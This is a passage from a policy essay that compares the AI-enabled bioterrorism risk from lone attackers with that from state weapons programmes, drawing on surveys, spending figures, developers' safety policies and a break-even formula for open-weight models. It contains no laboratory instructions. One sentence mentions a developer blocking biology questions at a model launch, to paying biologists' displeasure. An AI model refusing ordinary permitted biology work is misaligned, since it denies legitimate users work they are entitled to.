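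*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments that found this effect. In one, people said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, people offered no more to remove a risk ten times as large. In the other, people asked for the same payment to face a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of a shock was 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

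These results show that people are insensitive to probability, which is different from being too afraid. Suppose someone would pay $100 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the same to remove a one-in-100,000 risk. The first offer implies that a life is worth $100 million, and the second implies $10 million. At least one must be wrong, but the first could be too high or the second too low. Righetti thinks AI could raise the yearly chance of a terrorist epidemic about sevenfold. People who neglect probability would be about as frightened before that increase as after it, so they might worry too much now and too little later.

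Psychologists who study risk perception, such as Paul Slovic, have found that people particularly dread hazards that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable and forced on them. A man-made plague has all three features. An attack can also make the danger feel closer. In November 2001, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed 973 Americans for *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003). People's estimates of the risk from terrorism depended on whether they lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but their estimates of everyday risks such as violent crime did not. Emotion may explain this, but New York is also a more likely target than most places.

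Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments neglect probability too, because officials are human and have to answer to frightened voters. In a related paper, Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that overreaction is especially likely when officials can win credit for acting. Their evidence about governments consists of examples, such as the response to shark attacks, so it is weaker than their evidence about individuals.

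### The reaction after 2001

Before September 2001, senior American officials worried too little about terrorists. Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that the CIA repeatedly warned them in the spring and summer of 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. The officials were so preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq that they discounted the idea that a group without a state could be a serious threat.

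After the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters, the same officials feared that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction. Vice President Dick Cheney took a full biohazard suit with him when he travelled. Some of what the officials learned was alarming. The CIA discovered that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who had shown him a sketch of a bomb. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons. But having a sketch is far from being able to build a bomb, and Bergen thinks officials who knew the history of Aum Shinrikyo would have been more sceptical.

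This fear helped make the case for invading Iraq in March 2003. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda, but he had no such weapons and was not al-Qaeda's ally. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The United States had invaded partly to prevent an alliance between Saddam's government and al-Qaeda, but the war helped bring some of his former officials together with al-Qaeda members in a new group, which set off the chlorine bombs of 2006 and 2007.

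The Iraq case does not show that governments should worry less about terrorists and more about states. American officials were wrong about Iraq's weapons as well as its links to terrorists. In the summer of 2001, when they were concentrating on states, they missed the September 11 plot, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

### Whether the money was well spent

Milton Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, calculates that the US government authorised $57 billion for defence against biological weapons in the years after the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Infections caught in American hospitals killed about 99,000 people every year.

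*Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) makes a more telling comparison, because it compares spending on two kinds of medical research. The 2006 budget gave the National Institutes of Health $1.76 billion for biodefence research, while the institutes were spending $120 million on influenza, which killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year and could cause a pandemic at any time. In March 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter objecting to these priorities.

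Leitenberg also complains that the government started spending without a proper assessment of who might attack and what they could do. The Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying the harm each could do by the likelihood of an attack, but the likelihoods were largely experts' guesses. Leitenberg doubts that the intelligence agencies had much to contribute, since few if any terrorist groups were working on such weapons.

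The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart make a similar case about terrorism in general. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, they estimate that by 2010 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the 2001 attacks. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they calculate that to be worth the money, the extra spending would have to prevent more than four otherwise successful attacks every day, each the size of the car bombing attempted in New York's Times Square in 2010. They conclude in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) that avoiding overreaction is by far the most cost-effective way to counter terrorism.

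Their argument is strong for car bombs, but it doesn't transfer easily to biology, where a single attack could kill millions. If a government will spend $10 million to save a life, which is close to the figure US agencies use, Leitenberg's $57 billion (about $7 billion a year) would have to save 700 lives a year. If a terrorist epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, as Righetti estimates, the spending would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of one by about 0.03 percentage points. A good programme might achieve that cut, which is a fifth of Righetti's estimate of the whole risk in early 2025.

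The result changes if the government counts only American lives. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so an epidemic that spread evenly would kill about 100,000 Americans. The spending would then have to cut the yearly chance by 0.7 percentage points, which is more than four times the whole risk. Including economic damage and any benefit against natural disease, which both versions leave out, would make the spending look better. Even so, money for vaccines and outbreak detection is easier to defend than money for research on agents that only an attacker would spread, because it is useful even if no terrorist ever attacks.

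### The Lugar survey

In 2004 and 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked 132 experts about the risk from weapons of mass destruction, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives their median estimate of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" as 10 per cent over five years and 20 per cent over ten. The averages were 19.7 and 32.6 per cent. Lugar put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at up to 70 per cent over ten years. Nearly four-fifths of the experts thought their country spent too little on stopping the spread of these weapons, and none thought it spent too much.

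Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of these attacks had happened by 2024, and they judge that the experts predicted poorly. The experts' estimates of the chance of a biological attack within ten years ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and an unusually large number fell between 50 and 59 per cent. Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts answered 50 per cent because they had no idea, as people often do.

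The lack of a biological attack is only weak evidence against the biological forecast. If the chance of an attack over ten years was 32.6 per cent, the chance of no attack was about two in three. If the risk stayed the same for a second decade, there was still a 45 per cent chance of no attack in twenty years. The combined forecast did worse, because a 70 per cent risk in each decade would leave only a 9 per cent chance of two decades without any of the four kinds of attack.

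Other writers treated these guesses as findings. Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, and he wanted it to draw attention to the problem. But Booker and colleagues found 119 documents citing it and judged that about 88 per cent used it uncritically, including 15 that raised doubts about the survey but used its numbers anyway. The same could happen to current estimates of the risk from AI, which also depend on the judgement of small groups of experts. Righetti's figures at least come with ranges and an explanation of each step, which Lugar's experts had no chance to give.

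### False alarms and rare events

People have wrongly predicted biological disaster for decades. Leitenberg quotes a prediction from a 1961 magazine article that nuclear, chemical or biological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980, "barring a miracle". In 1986 Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, argued that advances in microbiology and their spread around the world were making biological weapons a greater threat. In January 2005 Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, said a bioterrorist attack within ten years was "inevitable".

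The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* compares AI with genetic engineering and gene synthesis, which also had both good and bad uses. Over the past two decades, some of the key advances in biology have not been used in weapons, and terrorists have used only basic methods. The article argues that if making a biological weapon were easy, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

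These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that an attack is imminent, but they are weak evidence that the risk is small. Even if the chance of a terrorist epidemic were 1 per cent a year, half a century without one would be more likely than not. An analyst comparing past deaths would rank bioterrorism below bee stings, because a rare event with a very large death toll does not affect the average until it happens.

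Leitenberg accepts this reasoning for influenza. In 2005 he wanted more money to prepare for a pandemic that had not happened yet, and cited forecasts of 7.5 million to 360 million deaths. Influenza pandemics had happened three times in the twentieth century, while no terrorist has ever started an epidemic, and Covid-19 later showed how much harm a pandemic can do without a known attacker. This justifies spending more on influenza than on bioterrorism, but it doesn't justify treating the risk of bioterrorism as negligible.

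Bergen agrees that officials exaggerated the danger after 2001, but thinks AI and advances in biology are now lowering the barriers that stopped earlier terrorists. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in a preface to a book on Pearl Harbor that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Bergen takes the current warnings seriously partly because they come from the leaders of AI companies and not from politicians.

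That is a weak reason by itself. A company that says its product could be used to build weapons is also saying that the product is powerful, and developers of closed models would gain from rules that restrict open-weight competitors. But these companies sometimes act on their warnings to their own disadvantage. Anthropic blocked biology questions when it launched Fable 5, which probably displeased biologists who were paying for the model.

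A better reason is that AI, unlike the earlier technologies, can provide some of the training people need. Gene synthesis gave a better tool to people who still had to be trained. The Bulletin article cites British intelligence experts who compared AI to an extremely junior analyst in July 2023, but that description no longer fits models that outscore virologists on written tests. The article's argument that living organisms are unpredictable and take long trial and error to work with has held up better. Novices in the Active Site trial got little measurable benefit from AI in the laboratory.

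So earlier false alarms are most relevant to practical work, which AI has changed least. They are less relevant to planning and troubleshooting, where models have improved quickly. Byman and Subrahmanian write for CSIS that a small probability of catastrophe still justifies sustained vigilance, but that analysts shouldn't assume AI removes every barrier.

### Which attackers AI developers describe

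If fear of terrorism distorts priorities in AI, it should show up in the safety policies in which developers set their capability thresholds. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The table sorts what they wrote about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (It leaves out xAI, whose entry is unclear.)

| Attackers the policy describes | Developers |
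|---|---|
| Beginners or other non-experts | Amazon, G42 |
| Actors with low to medium resources | Google DeepMind |
| Less skilled attackers, and also experts or well-resourced groups | Anthropic, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| None | Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia |

None of the descriptions in these eleven policies names a government. Google mentions "well-resourced state actors", but under hacking. OpenAI refers to "terrorists" and "non-state actors". Some broader phrases, such as Anthropic's "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", could cover a state programme, and Anthropic has discussed state programmes explicitly elsewhere. But someone who read only the policies would think mostly of a student, a small cell or a terrorist group.

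Developers have reasons other than dread for this focus. People with little skill have the most to learn from a chatbot, and in its policy Google expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most. According to the Bulletin article, when OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023, it judged that the model's information would be most useful to individuals and non-state actors without scientific training.

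Companies can also test the risk from terrorists more easily, because they can run an uplift trial with students but not with a secret weapons programme. Their safeguards have a better chance of stopping a beginner than a government that can hire experts, disguise its users or steal the model. It makes sense for companies to concentrate on the people they can stop, as long as they don't assume that those people are the most dangerous.

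This justification works better for closed models than for open-weight ones, whose developers can't take them back and can stop hardly anyone from misusing them after release. The policies also contain almost nothing that applies to the middle powers, which gain most from a private copy of a model. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of attackers at all.

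### Are conventional attacks neglected?

Some critics agree that AI developers should worry about terrorists but think they are worrying about the wrong weapons. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. AI companies have hired specialists in weapons of mass destruction and fund outside work on these weapons, but do much less about conventional attacks. Brobst wants the companies to treat both threats as similarly important.

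The interviews with former Boko Haram members showed that militants are already using AI for this purpose. Brobst adds that police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build a bomb. He argues that better information could make ordinary attacks far deadlier. The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people by his count, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, and he attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. He probably overstates the role of knowledge, because attackers also differ in their targets, luck and how many people they want to kill.

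A rough calculation suggests that biology can still deserve more attention than conventional weapons. If terrorists killed 8,000 people a year with conventional weapons and AI made their attacks 10 per cent deadlier, AI would add 800 deaths a year. Righetti's median estimates imply that AI could eventually add about 12,000 expected deaths a year through engineered epidemics. Biology would therefore come first unless Righetti's figure were more than 15 times too high.

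One advantage of Brobst's case is that the harm is already happening and is easier to measure. An AI company that improved its safeguards against bomb-making could find out within a few years whether they had helped, but it might never know whether it had prevented an epidemic. The two goals also compete less than Brobst's comparison suggests, since a company may use the same monitoring to detect users planning shootings and users seeking biological weapons, though the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor for either.

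### Can publicity create attackers?

Leitenberg thinks exaggerated warnings about bioterrorism are dangerous because they give terrorists the idea. His best evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, sent to a colleague in April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how simple they were to produce. Leitenberg traces this to statements by American officials in 1996 and 1997. In 2005 he called such exaggeration "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorists' interest.

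The message is unusually direct evidence of what interested a terrorist leader, but it comes from one organisation. Publicity of this kind can't explain Aum Shinrikyo's interest, because the group was already spraying what it thought was a toxin around Tokyo in 1990. Leitenberg himself describes al-Qaeda's biological work as extremely incompetent and says it had barely begun when allied forces captured its facilities in December 2001.

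Interest in bioterrorism would matter more if AI made attempts more likely to succeed. In Righetti's model, doubling the number of people who try doubles the risk. According to a Vox headline quoted in the Bulletin article, ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". If headlines like that persuaded even one more capable person a year to try, they could add more risk than many improvements to an AI model.

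Keeping quiet about the danger is also risky, because governments will not pay for defences against a threat that nobody mentions. Some of the people Leitenberg criticises openly defend exaggeration on these grounds. But al-Zawahiri's message suggests a way to warn people without encouraging attackers. The claim that biological weapons were easy to make caught his attention. Officials and AI companies can say that an engineered epidemic would be terrible and, accurately, that most people who tried to cause one would fail.

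## How can the two risks be compared?

We can compare the risks from lone attackers and state programmes by estimating four numbers for each: how likely a large release is in a given year, how much AI raises that chance, how much of the rise depends on open-weight models, and how many people a release would kill. These estimates are rough, especially for states, but we can still work out what someone would have to believe to rank one risk above the other.

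### One formula for both actors

Added expected deaths per year = yearly probability of a large release × proportional increase due to AI × share of that increase due to open weights × deaths per release

The yearly probability is the chance of a large release without help from AI. For a lone attacker, only a deliberate attack counts. For a state, the figure should also include an accident at a weapons laboratory, a theft by an insider and a weapon handed to somebody else, because each could kill people on the same scale as a deliberate attack.

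If AI makes a release a fifth more likely, the proportional increase is 0.2. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, a proportional increase of 6, or 600 per cent. No equivalent figure exists for states, because nobody has published a trial with teams like those that states have.

The share due to open weights is the fraction of the increase that would disappear if developers kept the weights private. It is 1 if the attacker would have no other useful model, and 0 if they could do just as well with a closed, stolen or home-made one.

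Deaths per release should be an average over all possible releases, including the few very bad ones. The formula leaves out the possibility that AI makes a weapon deadlier, which matters most for states. But the proportional increase can cover this effect too, because making a release a fifth deadlier adds as many expected deaths as making it a fifth more likely.

### A break-even example

As an illustration, suppose that AI help for lone attackers causes 12,000 additional deaths a year, the difference between Righetti's median estimates with and without AI, and that open-weight models account for all of them. How high would the risk from states have to be to add as many deaths?

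If a state release would kill 10 million people, the annual probability of a release, the proportional increase due to AI and the share of that increase due to open weights must multiply to 0.12 per cent. Suppose AI raises the probability by a fifth, and open weights account for a tenth of that increase because most governments have other ways to get a good model. The baseline probability of a state release must then be 6 per cent a year. If open weights account for the whole increase, 0.6 per cent a year is enough.

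If the release would kill only 1 million people, the required baselines are ten times as high, at 60 per cent and 6 per cent.

The higher figures don't fit the historical record. If states had had a 6 per cent chance every year since 1945 of a release that killed at least a million people, the chance of going 80 years without one would have been less than 1 per cent. At 0.6 per cent a year, it would have been 62 per cent, so that figure is compatible with the record. On these assumptions, states add more risk than lone attackers only if a release would kill about 10 million people and open weights provide most of the help that states get from AI.

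### What would reverse the ranking

The result depends heavily on the estimate for lone attackers. The table keeps the assumptions that a state release would kill 10 million people and that AI raises the state risk by a fifth.

| Added deaths a year from lone attackers | Baseline state risk needed if open weights account for a tenth of the state increase | Baseline needed if they account for all of it |
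|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (rough average from Righetti's model) | 25% a year | 2.5% a year |
| 12,000 (gap between Righetti's medians) | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2,000 (gap between the medians of Righetti's subject experts) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,200 (the 12,000 figure, if an earlier open-weight model already gives nine-tenths of the help) | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The average is the fairest figure to compare with an average for states, and it favours ranking lone attackers as the greater risk. Using the subject experts' figure makes it much easier for states to rank higher.

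The last row assumes that an earlier open-weight model already gives lone attackers nine-tenths of the help they would get from a new one. The new release then adds only 1,200 deaths a year through lone attackers, and a state risk of 0.06 per cent a year could be enough to match that. But states can download the earlier model too. If it also gives them nine-tenths of the help, the added deaths fall tenfold for both groups, and the ranking of the two risks stays the same.

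The ranking of the two risks changes only if the earlier model is a better substitute for the new one for terrorists than for states, or the reverse. A trained team may be able to use a new model's extra ability at once, while a beginner is still struggling with basic laboratory work. But a model that gives bad advice less often helps most when the user can't recognise bad advice. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect is larger.

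The size of AI's effect on states matters just as much. If AI doubled the state risk instead of raising it by a fifth, the 0.6 per cent in the example would fall to 0.12 per cent.

The share due to open weights also differs between states, so an average should count the states most likely to cause a release more heavily. If most of the danger comes from a middle power such as Russia, which has the most to gain from open weights, a share of a tenth is probably too low.

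None of these figures includes the risk from organised groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, which Righetti's model leaves out. The total risk from non-state actors is therefore higher than the risk from lone attackers.

### Published comparisons

Few people have published estimates for both states and terrorists. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, counted 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which a state used, or may have used, biological weapons, which is about a 20 per cent chance a year. They halved that figure because many of the cases occurred during wars between great powers, which are rare. For terrorists and criminals, they assumed one incident a year, usually with few or no deaths.

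The last column of the table multiplies their figures together, using a world population of 8 billion for extinction.

| | Frequency or chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist or criminal incident | About one | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Smaller state attack | 10% | 100–1,000 | 10–100 |
| Larger state attack | 1% | 10,000–100,000 | 100–1,000 |
| Human extinction through terrorism | 1.4 in a million | Everyone | About 11,000 |
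| Human extinction through biological warfare | 0.5 in a million | Everyone | About 4,000 |

States are about a hundred times as dangerous as terrorists for attacks of the size seen in history, but terrorists are nearly three times as dangerous for attacks large enough to cause extinction.

The extinction figures depend on extrapolating far beyond past attacks. Past attacks with chemical and biological weapons roughly follow a power law, in which an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. The chance that an attack kills more than x people is x to the power of −0.5, which gives 14 in a million for 5 billion deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction.

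For wars the exponent is −0.41, so a larger share of wars than of terrorist attacks are very deadly. But the estimate assumes that only one new war starts every two years, and that biological weapons would be responsible for the deaths in a tenth of the worst wars.

Small changes to these assumptions reverse the order. If the power for terrorism were −0.55 instead of −0.5, war would be slightly more dangerous than terrorism. War would also rank first if biological weapons were responsible in three-tenths of the worst wars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their results rough first guesses, and the results are too uncertain to rank terrorists and states.

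Forecasters in a 2022 tournament answered separate questions about states and non-state actors. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the median forecasts of 89 superforecasters and a small group of experts on biological risk.

| Expected number of attacks by 2050 | By states | By non-state actors |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 deaths, superforecasters | 1 | 1 |
| Over 1,000 deaths, experts | 1.4 | 2 |
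| Over 100,000 deaths, superforecasters | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Over 100,000 deaths, experts | 0 | 0 |

The superforecasters thought states were four times as likely as non-state actors to be responsible for the largest attacks. Spread over 28 years, their figures come to about 0.5 per cent a year for states and 0.14 per cent for non-state actors. The figure for non-state actors is close to Righetti's 0.15 per cent for lone attackers in early 2025, although the two figures cover different events.

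The 0.5 per cent is the closest published figure to a baseline for the break-even example, but it doesn't quite fit. Most attacks that killed more than 100,000 people would kill far fewer than 10 million. The forecasters also presumably allowed for some help from new technology, and they didn't count accidents.

For accidents, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent that American research on enhanced viruses would accidentally cause a pandemic. Secret weapons programmes might be safer or more dangerous than this research. Even using the top of the study's range and assuming that every state attack in the forecast would kill 10 million people, the total only just reaches 0.6 per cent.

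So by the published numbers, lone attackers are the greater risk if AI lets them cause 12,000 more deaths a year. If the increase is only 2,000, states could well be the greater risk, provided that open weights account for most of what states gain from AI.

The experts' forecasts are hard to use. Only 14 experts took part, eight of whom were graduate students. Their median forecast for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths was zero, yet the seven who completed the final survey gave a median 1 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of something the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

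Boddie's *Assessing the Biological Threat* presents an earlier survey of 59 experts, who thought states significantly less likely than non-state actors to use biological weapons, and open use by a state particularly unlikely. These answers compare how likely each group is to attack, but not how many people each would kill. The related article by Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, calls this type of assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

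The best-known estimate doesn't separate terrorists from states. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over about a century, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord's figure is about 175 times the extinction risk that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two estimates imply over the same period. The blog post *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* objects that Ord gives too little support for such a high number. It also finds little credible support for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much lower ones.

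### Non-state actors first, states first, or neither

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more concerned about non-state actors than about states. Its *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) gives the "most pressing concern" as AI tools that could soon help non-state actors obtain biological agents. States already have experts, and CNAS thinks they are unlikely to launch large attacks soon because the weapons are so imprecise. Non-state actors have repeatedly tried to obtain biological weapons and mostly failed because the work is hard, so a model that helps with failed experiments could make them more likely to succeed.

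CNAS also quotes Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, who told Congress in 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving non-state actors. If he is right, more people may be trying than the public record suggests. But outsiders can't check how close these calls were.

CNAS's ranking could change if AI made it possible to aim a biological weapon at a particular region or population, because that would remove one of the main reasons why states hold back. CNAS considers such weapons speculative and thinks they may never work.

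People who think states pose the greater risk tend to emphasise how many people states have killed and how much harm they could do with even a small improvement in their capabilities. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that a war between great powers, or the collapse of the treaty against biological weapons, could give governments a reason to build far worse weapons as a deterrent. That is possible, but Cross and Carus point out that a government would find it hard to deter anyone with weapons it has to hide.

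A milder view is that states have had too little attention, whether or not they are the greater danger. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher. They think AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". This is a good argument for studying states more, but it doesn't show that they are the larger risk.

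Mauroni is sceptical about both risks. He asks why an angry loner would attempt something so difficult when he could buy a rifle, and which existing terrorist group wants a new biological weapon. He argues that familiar agents would be enough for states with a programme, and might also be harder to trace than an engineered one. He would rather spend the money on natural pandemics and on security in ordinary laboratories.

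Mauroni's questions are a useful check on estimates of how many people would try. But he also relies on agents being hard to spread, and that difficulty matters much less for a contagious virus. And a state that needs only old agents might still use an AI model to train its staff.

Some of the disagreement is about how many difficult steps an attacker has to complete. *Who Should We Fear More* sets out a simple mathematical model in which weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones but are less likely to succeed at each step. If an attack takes many steps, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

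Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at every step, and that ten powerful actors each have a 90 per cent chance.

| Steps needed | Weak actors who succeed | Powerful actors who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 24 | 5.9 |

If AI removes whole steps, people who worry about terrorists will probably be right. If it only makes each step a little easier, powerful actors could stay ahead for a long time. The trials so far suggest that AI has made planning easier but has not removed the laboratory work. The example also assumes that everyone tries, although few people and few governments would.

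Others prefer not to rank the two risks. In June 2025 more than 50 experts met in Washington to discuss AI and biology. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), they expected any danger to come both from wider access and from a higher ceiling on possible harm. The report recommends policies tailored to each actor. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on each risk.

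### Attackers who adapt

The formula gives a biological attack a fixed chance each year, rather like an earthquake, but attackers plan, watch what defenders do and change their minds. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council made this objection to the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. It argued that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", meaning that analysts should work out what attackers would do from their aims and from what they can see of the defences. The committee also found mathematical errors and recommended that nobody use the assessment until the department had corrected it.

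Brown and Cox (2011) show how fixed probabilities can lead to bad decisions in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000.

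Defending against both plans can save more lives than defending only against plan B, even if plan B looks better for the attacker. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work, and so uses it 60 per cent of the time and switches to plan A the other 40 per cent. Defending only against plan B then saves an average of 540,000 lives, while defending against both saves 576,000.

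An AI model might help with this kind of research. Brown and Cox suggest that better information could make the defender safer, because an attacker who learns that neither plan would work will give up. In their example, an attacker who can investigate both plans gives up 28 per cent of the time. However, he also stops wasting effort on plans that would fail, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent, and deaths increase even though there are fewer attacks. Estimates of how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success should therefore allow for the possibility that it also changes how many people go ahead.

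Another of their examples shows how historical records can mislead. Type B attacks succeed about twice as often as type A attacks, both for elite attackers and for ordinary ones. Yet in the combined figures, type A succeeds 46 per cent of the time and type B only 11 per cent, because ordinary attackers, who succeed less often, carried out nearly all the type B attacks. The poor record of biological terrorism may likewise be partly due to the people who happened to try it.

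The two risks can also affect each other. CSIS notes that terrorist groups usually adopt technology that is already on sale, in wide use or proven by governments and industry. If a state showed that a new biological weapon worked, terrorists might become more interested in having one. Separate calculations for states and terrorists would leave out this effect.

These objections are strongest when a government is deciding which targets to protect, because guarding one target can push an attacker towards another. They are weaker when a company is deciding whether to publish a model. If the company keeps its model private, a would-be attacker may switch to a rival's, but the formula can allow for that through the share due to open weights. The estimate of that share must reflect what attackers would do after the company's decision, not what they are doing now.

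Experts also disagree widely, which is a more basic problem. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Righetti points out that analysts using similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that experts predict the actions of foreign governments and fighters slightly worse than random guessing would. The superforecasters have a better record, but mostly on questions about the near future.

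### Why rough numbers are still useful

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give numbers are still making estimates, but ones that nobody can check. Suppose somebody thinks that open-weight models are dangerous mainly because of states, and also accepts the first set of assumptions in the break-even example. That person must believe that the baseline risk of a state release killing 10 million people is above 6 per cent a year. Most people would reject that figure, and would then have to give up either the view that states are the main danger or one of the assumptions.

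The critics accept part of this reply. The National Research Council's committee complained that the department had published only relative scores, which hid the size of the risk. It wanted officials to have "some sense of the magnitude", though it didn't think precise figures were possible or necessary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation, likewise objected that the assessment didn't show how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

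Righetti argues that a simple model with stated ranges helps people find exactly where they disagree. This has worked rather well for lone attackers, since it showed how much the risk estimate depends on how many people would try. Nobody has published an equally detailed model for states.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that uncertainty shouldn't reassure anyone. If an analyst wrongly estimates a risk at one in a million, the true figure can't be much lower in absolute terms, but it could be thousands of times higher. This is a good reason not to dismiss a small estimate, but it doesn't help rank the risks from states and terrorists, because it applies to both.

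People may repeat the numbers without the caveats, as they did with the Lugar survey. A break-even figure is harder to misuse than a forecast because it shows only what would have to be true, not whether it is.

### Which rule to use for ranking

Ranking the risks by expected deaths treats every life equally and accounts for both probability and scale, but the result can depend almost entirely on the rarest events. If an attack ten times as deadly is a third as likely, as in the power law for terrorism, each tenfold increase in deaths per attack adds about three times as many expected deaths as the previous one. The total then depends mostly on the largest attack the analyst considers possible.

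Ranking the risks by their worst case avoids estimating probabilities, but it doesn't give a clear answer either, because states are the most capable of causing a catastrophe and a few non-state groups have been the most willing. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction, and they know of no state programme that has tried to build a weapon capable of it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation opposes basing policy on worst cases and wants threat assessments to consider the political, social and technical obstacles to building a weapon.

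Brown and Cox recommend a more careful version of worst-case thinking. The defender lists all the probabilities that fit what he knows, then chooses the action with the lowest expected losses under the worst of them. For open-weight models, this approach would favour precautions that work reasonably well whether lone attackers or states are the larger risk.

The most practical rule is to rank the risks by how much a particular decision can reduce them. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that only managing a risk, not assessing it, reduces it. Brown and Cox similarly argue that information has no value if it can't change a decision. By this rule, a government should spend more on a risk it can cut in half than on a larger one it can hardly affect.

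Under this rule, some decisions don't depend on the ranking. A company deciding whether to publish a model should add up the extra deaths through states and non-state actors and weigh the total against the benefits, so it doesn't need to know which group adds more. Sometimes an estimate for one group is enough. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths from lone attackers at about $100 billion a year, which by itself would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety policy.

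The ranking matters much more to a government that must divide a fixed budget between, for example, screening DNA orders and monitoring foreign military laboratories.

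## Which measures work against which actor?

Most safeguards make one step of an attack harder, so they work best against people who already find that step hard. Nearly any safeguard therefore hinders a lone attacker a little, but few hinder a state much. Organised groups such as Aum Shinrikyo fall in between.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The developer of an open-weight model can't screen users' questions, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Data filtering removes documents about dangerous biology before training, so the model never learns what is in them.

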